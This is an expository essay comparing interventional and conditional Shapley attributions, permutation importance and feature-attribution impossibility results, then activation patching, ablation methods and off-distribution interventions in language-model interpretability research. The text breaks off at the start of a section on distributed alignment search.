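The two averages differ by exactly 1, because max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a for any number a, and 1 − Z has an average of 1. The attributions are therefore

φ1 = ½(1 + 1.083k) + ½(1 − 0.083k) = 1 + k/2

φ2 = ½(0.083k) + ½(1 − 1 − 1.083k) = −k/2

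With k = 10, the features receive attributions of 6 and −5 for a prediction of 1. Under the conditional method, knowing either feature reveals the other, so v(1) = v(2) = 1 and each feature gets 0.5, whatever k is.

With k = −2, the interventional attributions are 0 and 1. The same calculation for any real input (x, x) gives 0 and x, so the first feature never gets credit, although no test on real cases could distinguish this model from one that returns x1. A developer could exploit this to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack of this kind by Slack and colleagues, whose models discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial combinations that SHAP tests, so the explanations look fair.

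### The case for breaking the correlations

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional method by separating a person's features from the inputs to the program. A person's income may affect their savings, but the number in the income field has no effect on the number in the savings field. Inside the computer, the only causal arrows run from the fields to the output. If someone sets some fields by hand, the others keep their usual distribution, so

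E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. This result needs no knowledge of how income and savings are related in the world. By contrast, the conditional method confuses conditioning with intervening, like someone who expects closing the ice cream shops to reduce crime. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that SHAP's approximation was right all along, and that researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional definition were making it worse.

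They also ran simulations with random linear models and tests on motion data from smartphones. The interventional attributions came closer to those they treated as correct, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), where α_j is the feature's coefficient. That formula is itself the interventional attribution for a linear model, so the experiments show how much the two methods differ but can't settle which one is right.

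The example with k is harder for the interventional side. Rozenfeld argues that the interventional method's problems are practical, caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, whereas the conditional method is unsound in principle because it treats correlation as causation. But as with the combined tablet, more data of the same kind would not determine k. The attribution −k/2 correctly describes how the program responds to impossible inputs, which matters only if the program might ever receive them.

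### The case for staying on the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that feature attribution should not break the correlations between inputs. The "data manifold" is the region of input space where real cases lie. If some expression in the features equals zero in every real case, a developer can add any multiple of it to the model without changing any real prediction. Doing so changes interventional attributions but not conditional ones.

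Frye and colleagues tested this on census records from 1994. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in the output caused by switching the entry for sex. The new model was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. Its interventional attribution for sex was zero, but the conditional attributions for the two models were similar. They conclude that the interventional method hides a bias that is still there.

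That conclusion depends on what "bias" means. The second model had stopped responding to the entry for sex, as its training required, and the interventional method showed this correctly. The model still sorted people almost as before by using features correlated with sex. But a conditional attribution would also attribute some of the output to sex in a model that had never received it as an input, so it can't show whether a model uses sex directly or only features correlated with it.

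In a second experiment, where the right answer was known, Frye and colleagues generated cases with 20 features that normally move together, and made 1% of the cases outliers by giving the first five features the opposite value. A detector found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the five largest attributions. With the least noise, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong, and with the most noise, two thirds were. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional method mixes values from different cases, so it compares the real outlier with a population full of artificial ones.

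Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. Under squared error, that is the conditional average. They compared the methods on a model of mortgage default with 28 features computed from customers' bank accounts, such as the average balance. For one customer, the group of features that raised the risk most according to their conditional method lowered it most according to SHAP. Nobody knows the true attributions for this customer, so the example shows only how much the choice of method matters. In simulations, their estimates had much smaller errors than SHAP's, but they measured the errors against exact conditional values, so, like Janzing and colleagues, they judged the methods by the definition they favored.

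The conditional method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate average for each subset of the features, and 28 features have about 268 million subsets. Aas and colleagues sample the subsets and estimate how the missing features are distributed. Frye and colleagues train a second network to predict the original network's output from partial inputs. Both approaches add a statistical model that may itself be wrong.

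### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the purpose. The interventional method, which they call "true to the model", suits questions about a particular model, while the conditional method, which they call "true to the data", suits scientists who use a model to learn about the world.

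For the first purpose they trained a model of loan default on records from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional attribution, then set the highest-ranked ones to the population average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution equals the change in the model's score when that feature is set to its average. Still, it confirms that someone following the conditional method can end up changing features that have no effect on the model.

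For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes correlated with the ones the lasso had picked. This helps a biologist choose which genes to test next, but it is not evidence that any particular gene affects the response, since a gene with no effect also gets credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

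Kumar and colleagues doubt that either method works as a general measure of importance, and call the choice between them a catch-22. They object to the interventional method for the reason given in the example with k. They mention a model whose third feature is the product of the other two, so replacing one feature almost always creates an impossible input.

They object that the conditional method's results depend on which features the analyst lists. In the first example, the model returns x1. If we add a third feature that is an exact copy of x2, the model ignores it, but x1's share still falls from 0.55 to 0.4, because x1 contributes 1 in the third of the orders where it comes first and only 0.1 in the others. The feature x2 and its copy receive 0.3 each, so the two columns the model never uses now have more credit together than the one it does use. Kumar and colleagues point out that two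 fairness audits of the same model could reach different results because one of them included a redundant column. Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the attributions of correlated features and reporting one total per group. That makes the list easier to read, but here the analyst would have to put all three columns into one group, leaving nothing to compare.

### Causal and manifold-restricted versions

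Neither method accounts for how the features affect one another. Suppose x2 is a person's schooling, x1 is their income, and a model reads only income. If schooling raises income, schooling arguably deserves some credit for the prediction. Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed *causal Shapley values* for such cases. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) explains that these use v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], but with the intervention on the person rather than on the model's inputs, so changing a cause also changes its effects.

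With the correlation of 0.9, the attributions then depend on why the features are correlated. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the average of x1 to 0.9, and the attributions are 0.55 for x1 and 0.45 for x2. If x1 causes x2, or if a third variable causes both, setting x2 does not change x1, and the attributions are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. A related proposal, *asymmetric Shapley values*, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 causes x1, it gives 0.1 to x1 and 0.9 to x2.

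Rozenfeld uses the asymmetric version to argue against the conditional method. The asymmetric version gives attributions of (1, 0) for one direction of causation and (0.1, 0.9) for the other, and their average is exactly the conditional attributions of 0.55 and 0.45. In his view, the conditional method mixes two causal accounts that can't both be true.

Causal versions need a causal diagram, which the data alone do not supply. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation, but Rozenfeld replies that a method without explicit causal assumptions still makes them implicitly. Causal knowledge also doesn't always stop a method from evaluating the model on inputs that can't occur. In the example with k, suppose x2 causes x1. Setting x2 changes x1 to match, but setting x1 leaves x2 unchanged, so the method evaluates the model on an impossible pair. The causal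 Shapley values are then about 0.5 + 0.54k and 0.5 − 0.54k.

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which intervenes on the features but then discards any resulting input outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

This limits the influence of impossible inputs, and a developer can't hide a bias by changing the model outside Z. The definition requires the intervention to have a positive probability of landing in Z. When the two features are always equal, the real cases lie on a line, and a random draw has no chance of landing on it, so v(S) is undefined. An analyst could widen the line into a narrow band. But if the method sets x2 to 1 and keeps only inputs inside the band, x1 must be close to 1 as well. This restores the correlation that the intervention was meant to break, and as the band narrows, the attributions approach 0.5 each even if the model's output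 is just x1.

Yeh and colleagues earlier proposed multiplying the prediction by the probability density of the input, so that rare inputs get little weight. Taufiq and colleagues show that this fails in a simple case, the model f = exp(x1²/2) with two independent standard normal features x1 and x2. The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels f exactly. The product then depends only on x2, so the method gives no credit to x1, the only feature the model uses.

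### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature over a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles the feature's column, so that each case gets another case's value, and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling breaks the feature's correlations with the other inputs, as the interventional method does.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prove in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that when a feature is shuffled, the squared change in a linear model's predictions averages twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of correlations. With a nonlinear model, correlations can matter a great deal. Suppose the true response is x1, and consider the earlier model with k, which makes no errors on real cases. Shuffling x1 raises its mean squared error to 2 + 2k + k², and shuffling x2 raises it to k². For k = 0 these are 2 and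 0, and for k = 10 they are 122 and 100.

The three researchers conclude that measuring importance requires at least one more model. One option is to remove the feature, retrain and see how much accuracy falls. In the example, removing either feature does not lower accuracy, because the other is a perfect substitute, so both have an importance of zero. That is correct if a clinic wants to know whether it can stop collecting one of the two measurements, but someone who read the two zeros together might wrongly conclude that it could stop collecting both.

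*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) offers three alternatives to unrestricted permutation that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. These methods work when a feature still varies among cases that are otherwise alike. If two features are always equal, neither varies when the other is held fixed, so a shuffle that preserves their correlation leaves every case unchanged.

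### Impossibility results

Even without correlations, an attribution can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a model has one feature, whose value for a particular applicant is x. The attribution must equal the applicant's prediction, f(x), minus the average prediction. If a developer alters the model only for inputs far from x, the average can change enough to turn a positive attribution negative, even though the predictions for this applicant and anyone similar stay the same.

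Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extend this idea to many features. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own distribution.

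Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near x, such as whether raising a feature increases or decreases the output. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, any attribution could have come from a model fitting either description. So no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination of true and false positives than a coin toss. This is a worst-case result, and knowing more about the model can help. For example, the attributions are reliable if the model is linear.

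Interventional Shapley values are complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them. It does not cover conditional Shapley values when features are correlated, because they are then not linear. In the first example, the model is x1 plus a function of x2 that is always zero, and the conditional method still gives x2 a share of 0.45. This user would learn nothing from the 0.45 about what changing x2 does.

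Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP did little better than chance at predicting whether increasing the feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it.

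A second impossibility result does depend on correlation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. If x1 and x2 are collinear, two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one of which relies more on x1 and the other on x2. A faithful ranking has to put x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Leaving the two features unranked would avoid the conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability to users and regulators.

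### Choosing a method for a purpose

Recent advice mostly follows Chen and colleagues in matching the method to the question. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend interventional values for debugging and discovering how a model works, and conditional values for measuring how informative a feature is in the observed data. They want every study to name its value function, since a reader can't tell from a chart of attributions which one produced it. Software defaults make this choice easy to overlook. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default. It also notes that shapr, a package for the conditional version, reports no confidence intervals with established guarantees, so its users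 can't easily tell a small attribution from noise.

The interventional method suits debugging, because a broken sensor or a typing error changes one field alone. An attribution of −5 for a feature that should have no effect is a useful warning about inputs the model has never seen. An engineer who finds such an attribution should also run the model on real inputs to see whether the problem ever affects them.

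Interventional and conditional attribution answer different questions for an auditor. The interventional attribution for sex measures whether the model responds to that input, but a developer can manipulate the result. The conditional attribution is harder to manipulate, but it can be large even for a model that never receives sex as an input. An auditor who reports both should also say which columns were included and whether the ranking changes when the model is retrained.

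Neither method is a good basis for advice to a person. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An applicant with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the attribution is 2. The applicant might conclude that a higher x would help, but 2 is the highest possible score and any change would lower it. A better approach is to run the model on the applicant's record with the proposed change and report the new score. If the change is to save more each month, the new record also has to include whatever else would change as a result, such as a higher average balance and perhaps fewer purchases. The model doesn't predict those effects, so the adviser needs to know something about how the applicant's finances work.

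## Does patching an activation show what the network normally does?

Feature attribution changes a model's inputs, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how a network computes its answers, change its internal states. With access to the weights, they can set these states to any value, and the network will still return an output. But all the parts of an internal state are computed from the same text, so changing one part and keeping the rest may create a combination that no text would produce.

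### One head on one pair of prompts

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, is still a common test subject. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it keeps a list of 768 numbers, the *residual stream* state at that position. The state passes through 12 layers, and each layer adds its own output to it:

state after a layer = state before it + attention outputs + feed-forward output

The attention outputs come from 12 heads in each layer, which move information between positions. Each layer adds to the state instead of overwriting it, so later layers can also use what any earlier layer added.

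Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network continues with "Mary". To measure what one head contributes, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the network on this clean prompt and record its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
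3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new score difference with the first.

This is activation patching. Step 3 is an intervention, do(M = m′), where M is the head's output and m′ is its value from the corrupted run. The earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer keep their clean values, while everything later can change in response.

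### What to put in place of the missing part

Researchers often test whether a network needs a component by trying to remove it, which they call *ablation*. The later layers still need a number as input, so the experimenter has to choose one to replace the component's output. Suppose a head's output is a single number, 8 on half of the prompts and 12 on the other half.

| Ablation | Replacement | In this example |
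|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | the average over many prompts | 10 |
| Resample | the value from a randomly chosen prompt | 8 or 12 |
| Counterfactual | the value from a matched prompt without the relevant information | 8 or 12 |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage on average | depends on the later layers |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If the later layers rely on a steady input of about 10, zero ablation can badly damage the output even when the difference between 8 and 12 carries no useful information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mean ablation inserts 10, which also never occurs but is closer to the values that do. Resampling always inserts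 a value the head actually produces, but often one that belongs to a different prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can hurt the network's performance. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that the network needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the network treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals. To measure deletion alone, they propose replacing the activation with the constant that minimizes the average loss, found by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants and so can't be lower than the smallest of them.

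On prompts like the one about Mary and John, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 33% of its loss under mean ablation and 18% of its loss under resampling. Li and Janson conclude that most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. The methods also ranked components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling.

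Optimal ablation measures how well the network could perform without a component's information. It is weaker evidence about normal operation, because the best constant may be a value that the component never produces. Counterfactual ablation, the patching procedure described above, stays closer to normal operation but removes less information, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original. It also requires a matched prompt, which a researcher may be unable to write for a broad behavior.

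The choice of ablation method can decide a study's conclusion. *Circuits* are small sets of components or connections that are supposed to carry out a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they were extracted from, which might suggest specialization. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used counterfactual ablation to find circuits for completing code documentation, then tested them with other ablation methods. Under mean ablation, a circuit of 512 connections had an accuracy of 0.92 in one Llama model and 0.00 in a larger one.

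### Combinations the network never produces

A replacement can be a real value and still create an unreal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a state with two coordinates. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a center, and measure positions from that center. Take one state u = (u1, u2) and another v = (v1, v2), and combine the first coordinate of u with the second of v. The patched state is (u1, v2), and its squared distance from the center is

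u1² + v2²

Patching can produce a state outside the disc of radius r even though both original states lie in it. If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), taking the first coordinate from u and the second from v gives (r, r). This state is r√2 from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge.

If natural states are spread evenly over the disc and the experimenter picks pairs at random, about 9.5% of the patched states fall outside it. Grant and colleagues also prove that patching always stays within a set of natural states only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take individually. A convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, must therefore be a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. This is the overlap condition applied to the inside of a network, and it means that patching is certain to stay on the natural distribution only where the coordinates are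 not coupled.

Grant and colleagues then compared natural and altered states for three common methods:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two conditions to a state. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a task about which entity goes with which attribute.
- A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned features. They compared 2,000 reconstructed states from the same model with the originals.
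- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which directions of a state to swap between two runs. They compared 1,000 patched states with natural ones in an earlier experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grant and colleagues measured the gap between altered and natural states with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. This was true even of the autoencoder, whose reconstructions are supposed to leave the state unchanged. They stress that such a gap does not by itself invalidate a method or its conclusions.

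### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the natural distribution don't affect the output. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and v is a direction with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Adding v therefore changes nothing in later layers, even if no text would produce h + v. Grant and colleagues call this *harmless* divergence. Changing a coordinate from 5 to 2 is also harmless if it affects later layers only through its sign, even though the change may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

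Divergence is *pernicious* when it activates pathways that are silent on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a network decides between two classes by the sign of

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

and h1 always equals h2, like the doses in the combined tablet. The first two terms cancel on every natural input, so only h3 and h4 affect the decision. Now take a state (1, 1, 1, 1), for which y = 1, and copy h2 from the state (3, 3, −1, −1), for which y = −1. The patched state is (1, 3, 1, 1), and y is −1. The patch has switched the decision to that of the second state, as it would if h2 carried the class. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical networks.

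Their main example doesn't need exact cancellation. Three hidden units read a state of four numbers, and a positive total means class A:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The experimenter adds this vector to each B state to turn it into an A state.

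| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed. But the first makes h4 negative and works only by activating unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would count both patches as evidence of how the network recognizes class A.

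Grant and colleagues support this reading by moving the first patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two A states, after which the total falls to zero. This check is less decisive than it looks, because the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network does not classify it as A either. The second patched state has the same nearest point, so a patch that used only a normal pathway would also fail the check.

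A silent pathway can also have effects the experiment misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that the context supplies. The first patched state still gives A when that number is below 0.75, but it gives C at 0.9, where no natural state gives C. Someone who tested only contexts with low numbers would think the patch only turns B into A.

The harm from divergence depends on the claim. If an engineer wants to know whether adding the average difference makes the network answer A, both patches show that it does, regardless of which unit produces the effect. The first patch is misleading only as evidence about how the network recognizes A on ordinary inputs. Even a change that later layers ignore can mislead someone who studies the individual products inside the matrix multiplication, since these can change while their sum does not. A researcher may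 also deliberately use activations outside the natural distribution to test whether later layers ignore a direction.

Some recent work checks for divergence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its patched states stayed similar to the originals in direction and length. Patching at one position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position, with about the same divergence, recovered none. This is evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the recovery. But changing one small coordinate barely affects a state's overall direction and length, so these measures would miss a broken coupling like the one in the example with h1 and h2.

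*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched states by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average relative to the natural spread in each direction. It calls a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. A large effect outside the natural distribution is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the patch used a silent pathway. The default distance threshold of 2 also looks too low for states with many coordinates. If 768 coordinates follow a normal distribution, a typical natural state is about 28 from the average, so the library would flag nearly all natural states unless it rescales the distance.

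### Keeping patched states natural

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by adding a penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*, when they train DAS. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has value p and another has value q. They collect natural states with those values, average them, and penalize the patched state for its distance from that average and for pointing in a different direction. In the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less successful. Few natural states in the dataset had the required values, so they had to generate new inputs to obtain more.

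Grant and colleagues also trained a small network on artificial states from ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid. Using the penalty alone instead of the usual DAS objective reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches produced the intended class over 99% of the time either way. The penalty also improved accuracy when they trained the method on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was associated with lower accuracy on the new classes and accounted for 73% of the variation. But the runs used three different training objectives, so divergence and objective varied together, and the regression can't show which mattered. They also warn that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that silent pathways stay silent.

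Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole hypothesis about a computation. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what each represents. The method then replaces the value of each of these parts with its value on another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. The remaining parts get values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

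Every value in such a test is natural, but the combination may not be. Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately introduce divergence. In the example with h1 and h2, the hypothesis that only h3 and h4 matter is correct for natural inputs. It passes the test if the researcher takes h1 and h2 from the same random input, because they still cancel. If h1 and h2 come from different inputs, the output changes and the hypothesis fails.

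The most direct way to keep an intervention natural is to use only states like those the network produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the internal states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve formed a loop, with the days in weekly order. They then replaced the model's state with each of 50 successive points from one day to another, either along the loop or along a straight line.

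Along the loop, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary answers and added up how far the answers along each path deviated from this curve. The total was 0.34 for the loop and 0.93 for the straight line, and the ratio was similar for months, letters and ages. The two paths start and end at the same states, so these results apply only to the states in between.

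This measure favors a method designed to stay natural, so a second experiment is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of natural answers and searched for internal states that would produce it. The resulting paths bent toward the loop. For weekdays, the paths matched the loop with an R² of 0.77 and the straight line with an R² of 0.42, though for ages the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. The search was also limited to 32 of the 64 directions in which the researchers had fitted the curve.

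A researcher needs to know the categories and their order in advance to fit the curve. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, instead learned the geometry from differences between the model's outputs. Their paths gave more natural answers than the earlier methods for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages. They claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth curve of states exists, not that the true curve does. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, add that each feature of a sparse autoencoder may cover only a short stretch of such a curve. If so, turning up a single feature would push the state off the curve.

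A natural state can also have almost no effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers shuffled. They then replaced the state at a single layer, at the last position in the prompt, with the state from a run with correctly paired examples. This achieved less than 2% of the improvement they got by making the same replacement at that layer and every later one. Adding a steering vector, a fixed direction built from correct runs, also did very little when it was the size of the natural difference between the runs. It worked much better at 77 times that size in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model. Steering can therefore succeed without recreating the state that the model normally uses. It is unclear from these results how often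 steering needs such large changes, because Shih and colleagues chose these two settings for how well steering worked there.

### What natural moves cannot separate

Moving only through natural states limits what an experimenter can measure. If a loop of weekdays lies in a plane, each point on it has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, and steering along the loop changes both. If the experimenter holds sin θ at 0.5, only two values of cos θ, 0.87 and −0.87, keep the state on the loop, so any small change in cos θ alone leaves the natural set. Measuring the effect of one coordinate with the other fixed therefore requires states that the method is designed to avoid.

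In the example with h1 and h2, a natural change moves both by the same amount and doesn't change the output. An experimenter who makes only such changes will correctly conclude that the pair has no effect on the output for ordinary inputs. But they won't learn that h1 pushes the output up and h2 pushes it down, which would matter if further training or a deliberate attack made the two vary independently. The same problem arose with feature attribution, where keeping only inputs close to the real cases restored the correlation that the intervention was meant to break.

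An intervention can control two variables separately when they vary separately in the network's natural states. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model long sequences of words generated by a random walk on a five-by-five grid, and the model's states came to reflect the grid's layout. They fitted a curved surface to these states and could then change the row without changing the column, or the reverse. Every combination of row and column occurs on the grid, so the two coordinates have overlap even though the surface is curved.

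### A head's effect depends on the rest of the network

The experiment with Mary and John can also run in the other direction. Patching a corrupted value into the clean run is *noising*, and patching a clean value into the corrupted run is *denoising*. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two measure different quantities. Write Y(M, B) for the score difference, where M is the head's output and B is everything that reaches later layers without going through the head. Then

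noising = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean)

denoising = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

and noising minus denoising is the *interaction*, the amount by which the head's effect depends on the rest of the network. Suppose Y is simply M times B, and both are 1 in the corrupted run and 1 + d in the clean run. Noising gives d + d² and denoising gives d, so the interaction is d². If the runs are close, with d = 0.1, the estimates are 0.11 and 0.1. If d = 3, they are 12 and 3.

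Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the change in the head's output multiplied by the change in everything that bypasses the head and by the maximum curvature of the later computation. The interaction is therefore zero if the later computation is linear between the two runs. Their measurements fit this pattern. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the corrupted prompt had three new names, as in the example above, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

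In GPT-2 small, one head that copies the right name to the output contributed 2.58 to the score difference under denoising, more than any other head, but only 0.29 under noising. Heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They ranked among the most important under noising but had almost no effect under denoising, because restoring their output does little when the heads that use it are still corrupted. Each direction correctly measures a head's effect with the rest of the network in a different state, but neither gives the head's true contribution. A study that reports only one direction will miss some of the components involved.

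Groups of heads also interact. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit for this task lowered the score difference by about 4.8, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The heads outside the circuit raise the score difference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit's outputs are replaced. Backup heads, which take over when others fail, are hard to find because their effect also depends on whether other heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing heads one at a time identified the backups with a score of 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounted for the removal of other heads scored at least 0.94 with every replacement value.

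Patching one head at a time generally can't test whether two heads interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a head A that feeds into a head B. Summarize their outputs by two numbers, a and b, and suppose B settles at b = m·a + c. Patching A moves the pair along that line, and patching B leaves a at its clean value a0. So anyone can add a multiple of

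(a − a0)(b − m·a − c)

to a theory of the output without changing its prediction for any single patch, just as x1 − x2 made no difference to the records of the combined tablet. If the theory can be any polynomial of degree three or less, single patches leave 30% of its dimensions undetermined with two heads and 71% with five. Real heads only approximately follow such a line, so single patches do give some evidence about the extra term, though usually much less than patching both heads at once.

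Kadu and colleagues therefore set both outputs directly. They used the circuit for the task with Mary and John, where some heads direct attention away from the repeated name and others copy the remaining name to the output. In the median experiment, changing a head of the first kind altered a copying head's effect by 2.6% of its usual size, though the change could be much larger in individual states. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes on average. This doesn't conflict with the large interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for a copying head, because the two experiments changed different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the head's effect when everything that bypasses it is clean with its effect when all of that is corrupted, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed a single earlier head and fixed the copying head's output. This required combinations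 of outputs that GPT-2 would not generally produce by itself.

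## Can a learned direction succeed by a route the network never uses?

In the experiments with Mary and John, researchers chose a part of the network, such as one head, and patched all of it. But the information they want may lie along a direction that mixes many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction until patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Training can produce any direction that has this effect, including one that works only by putting the network in a state it would never reach on ordinary inputs.

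### How DAS learns a direction

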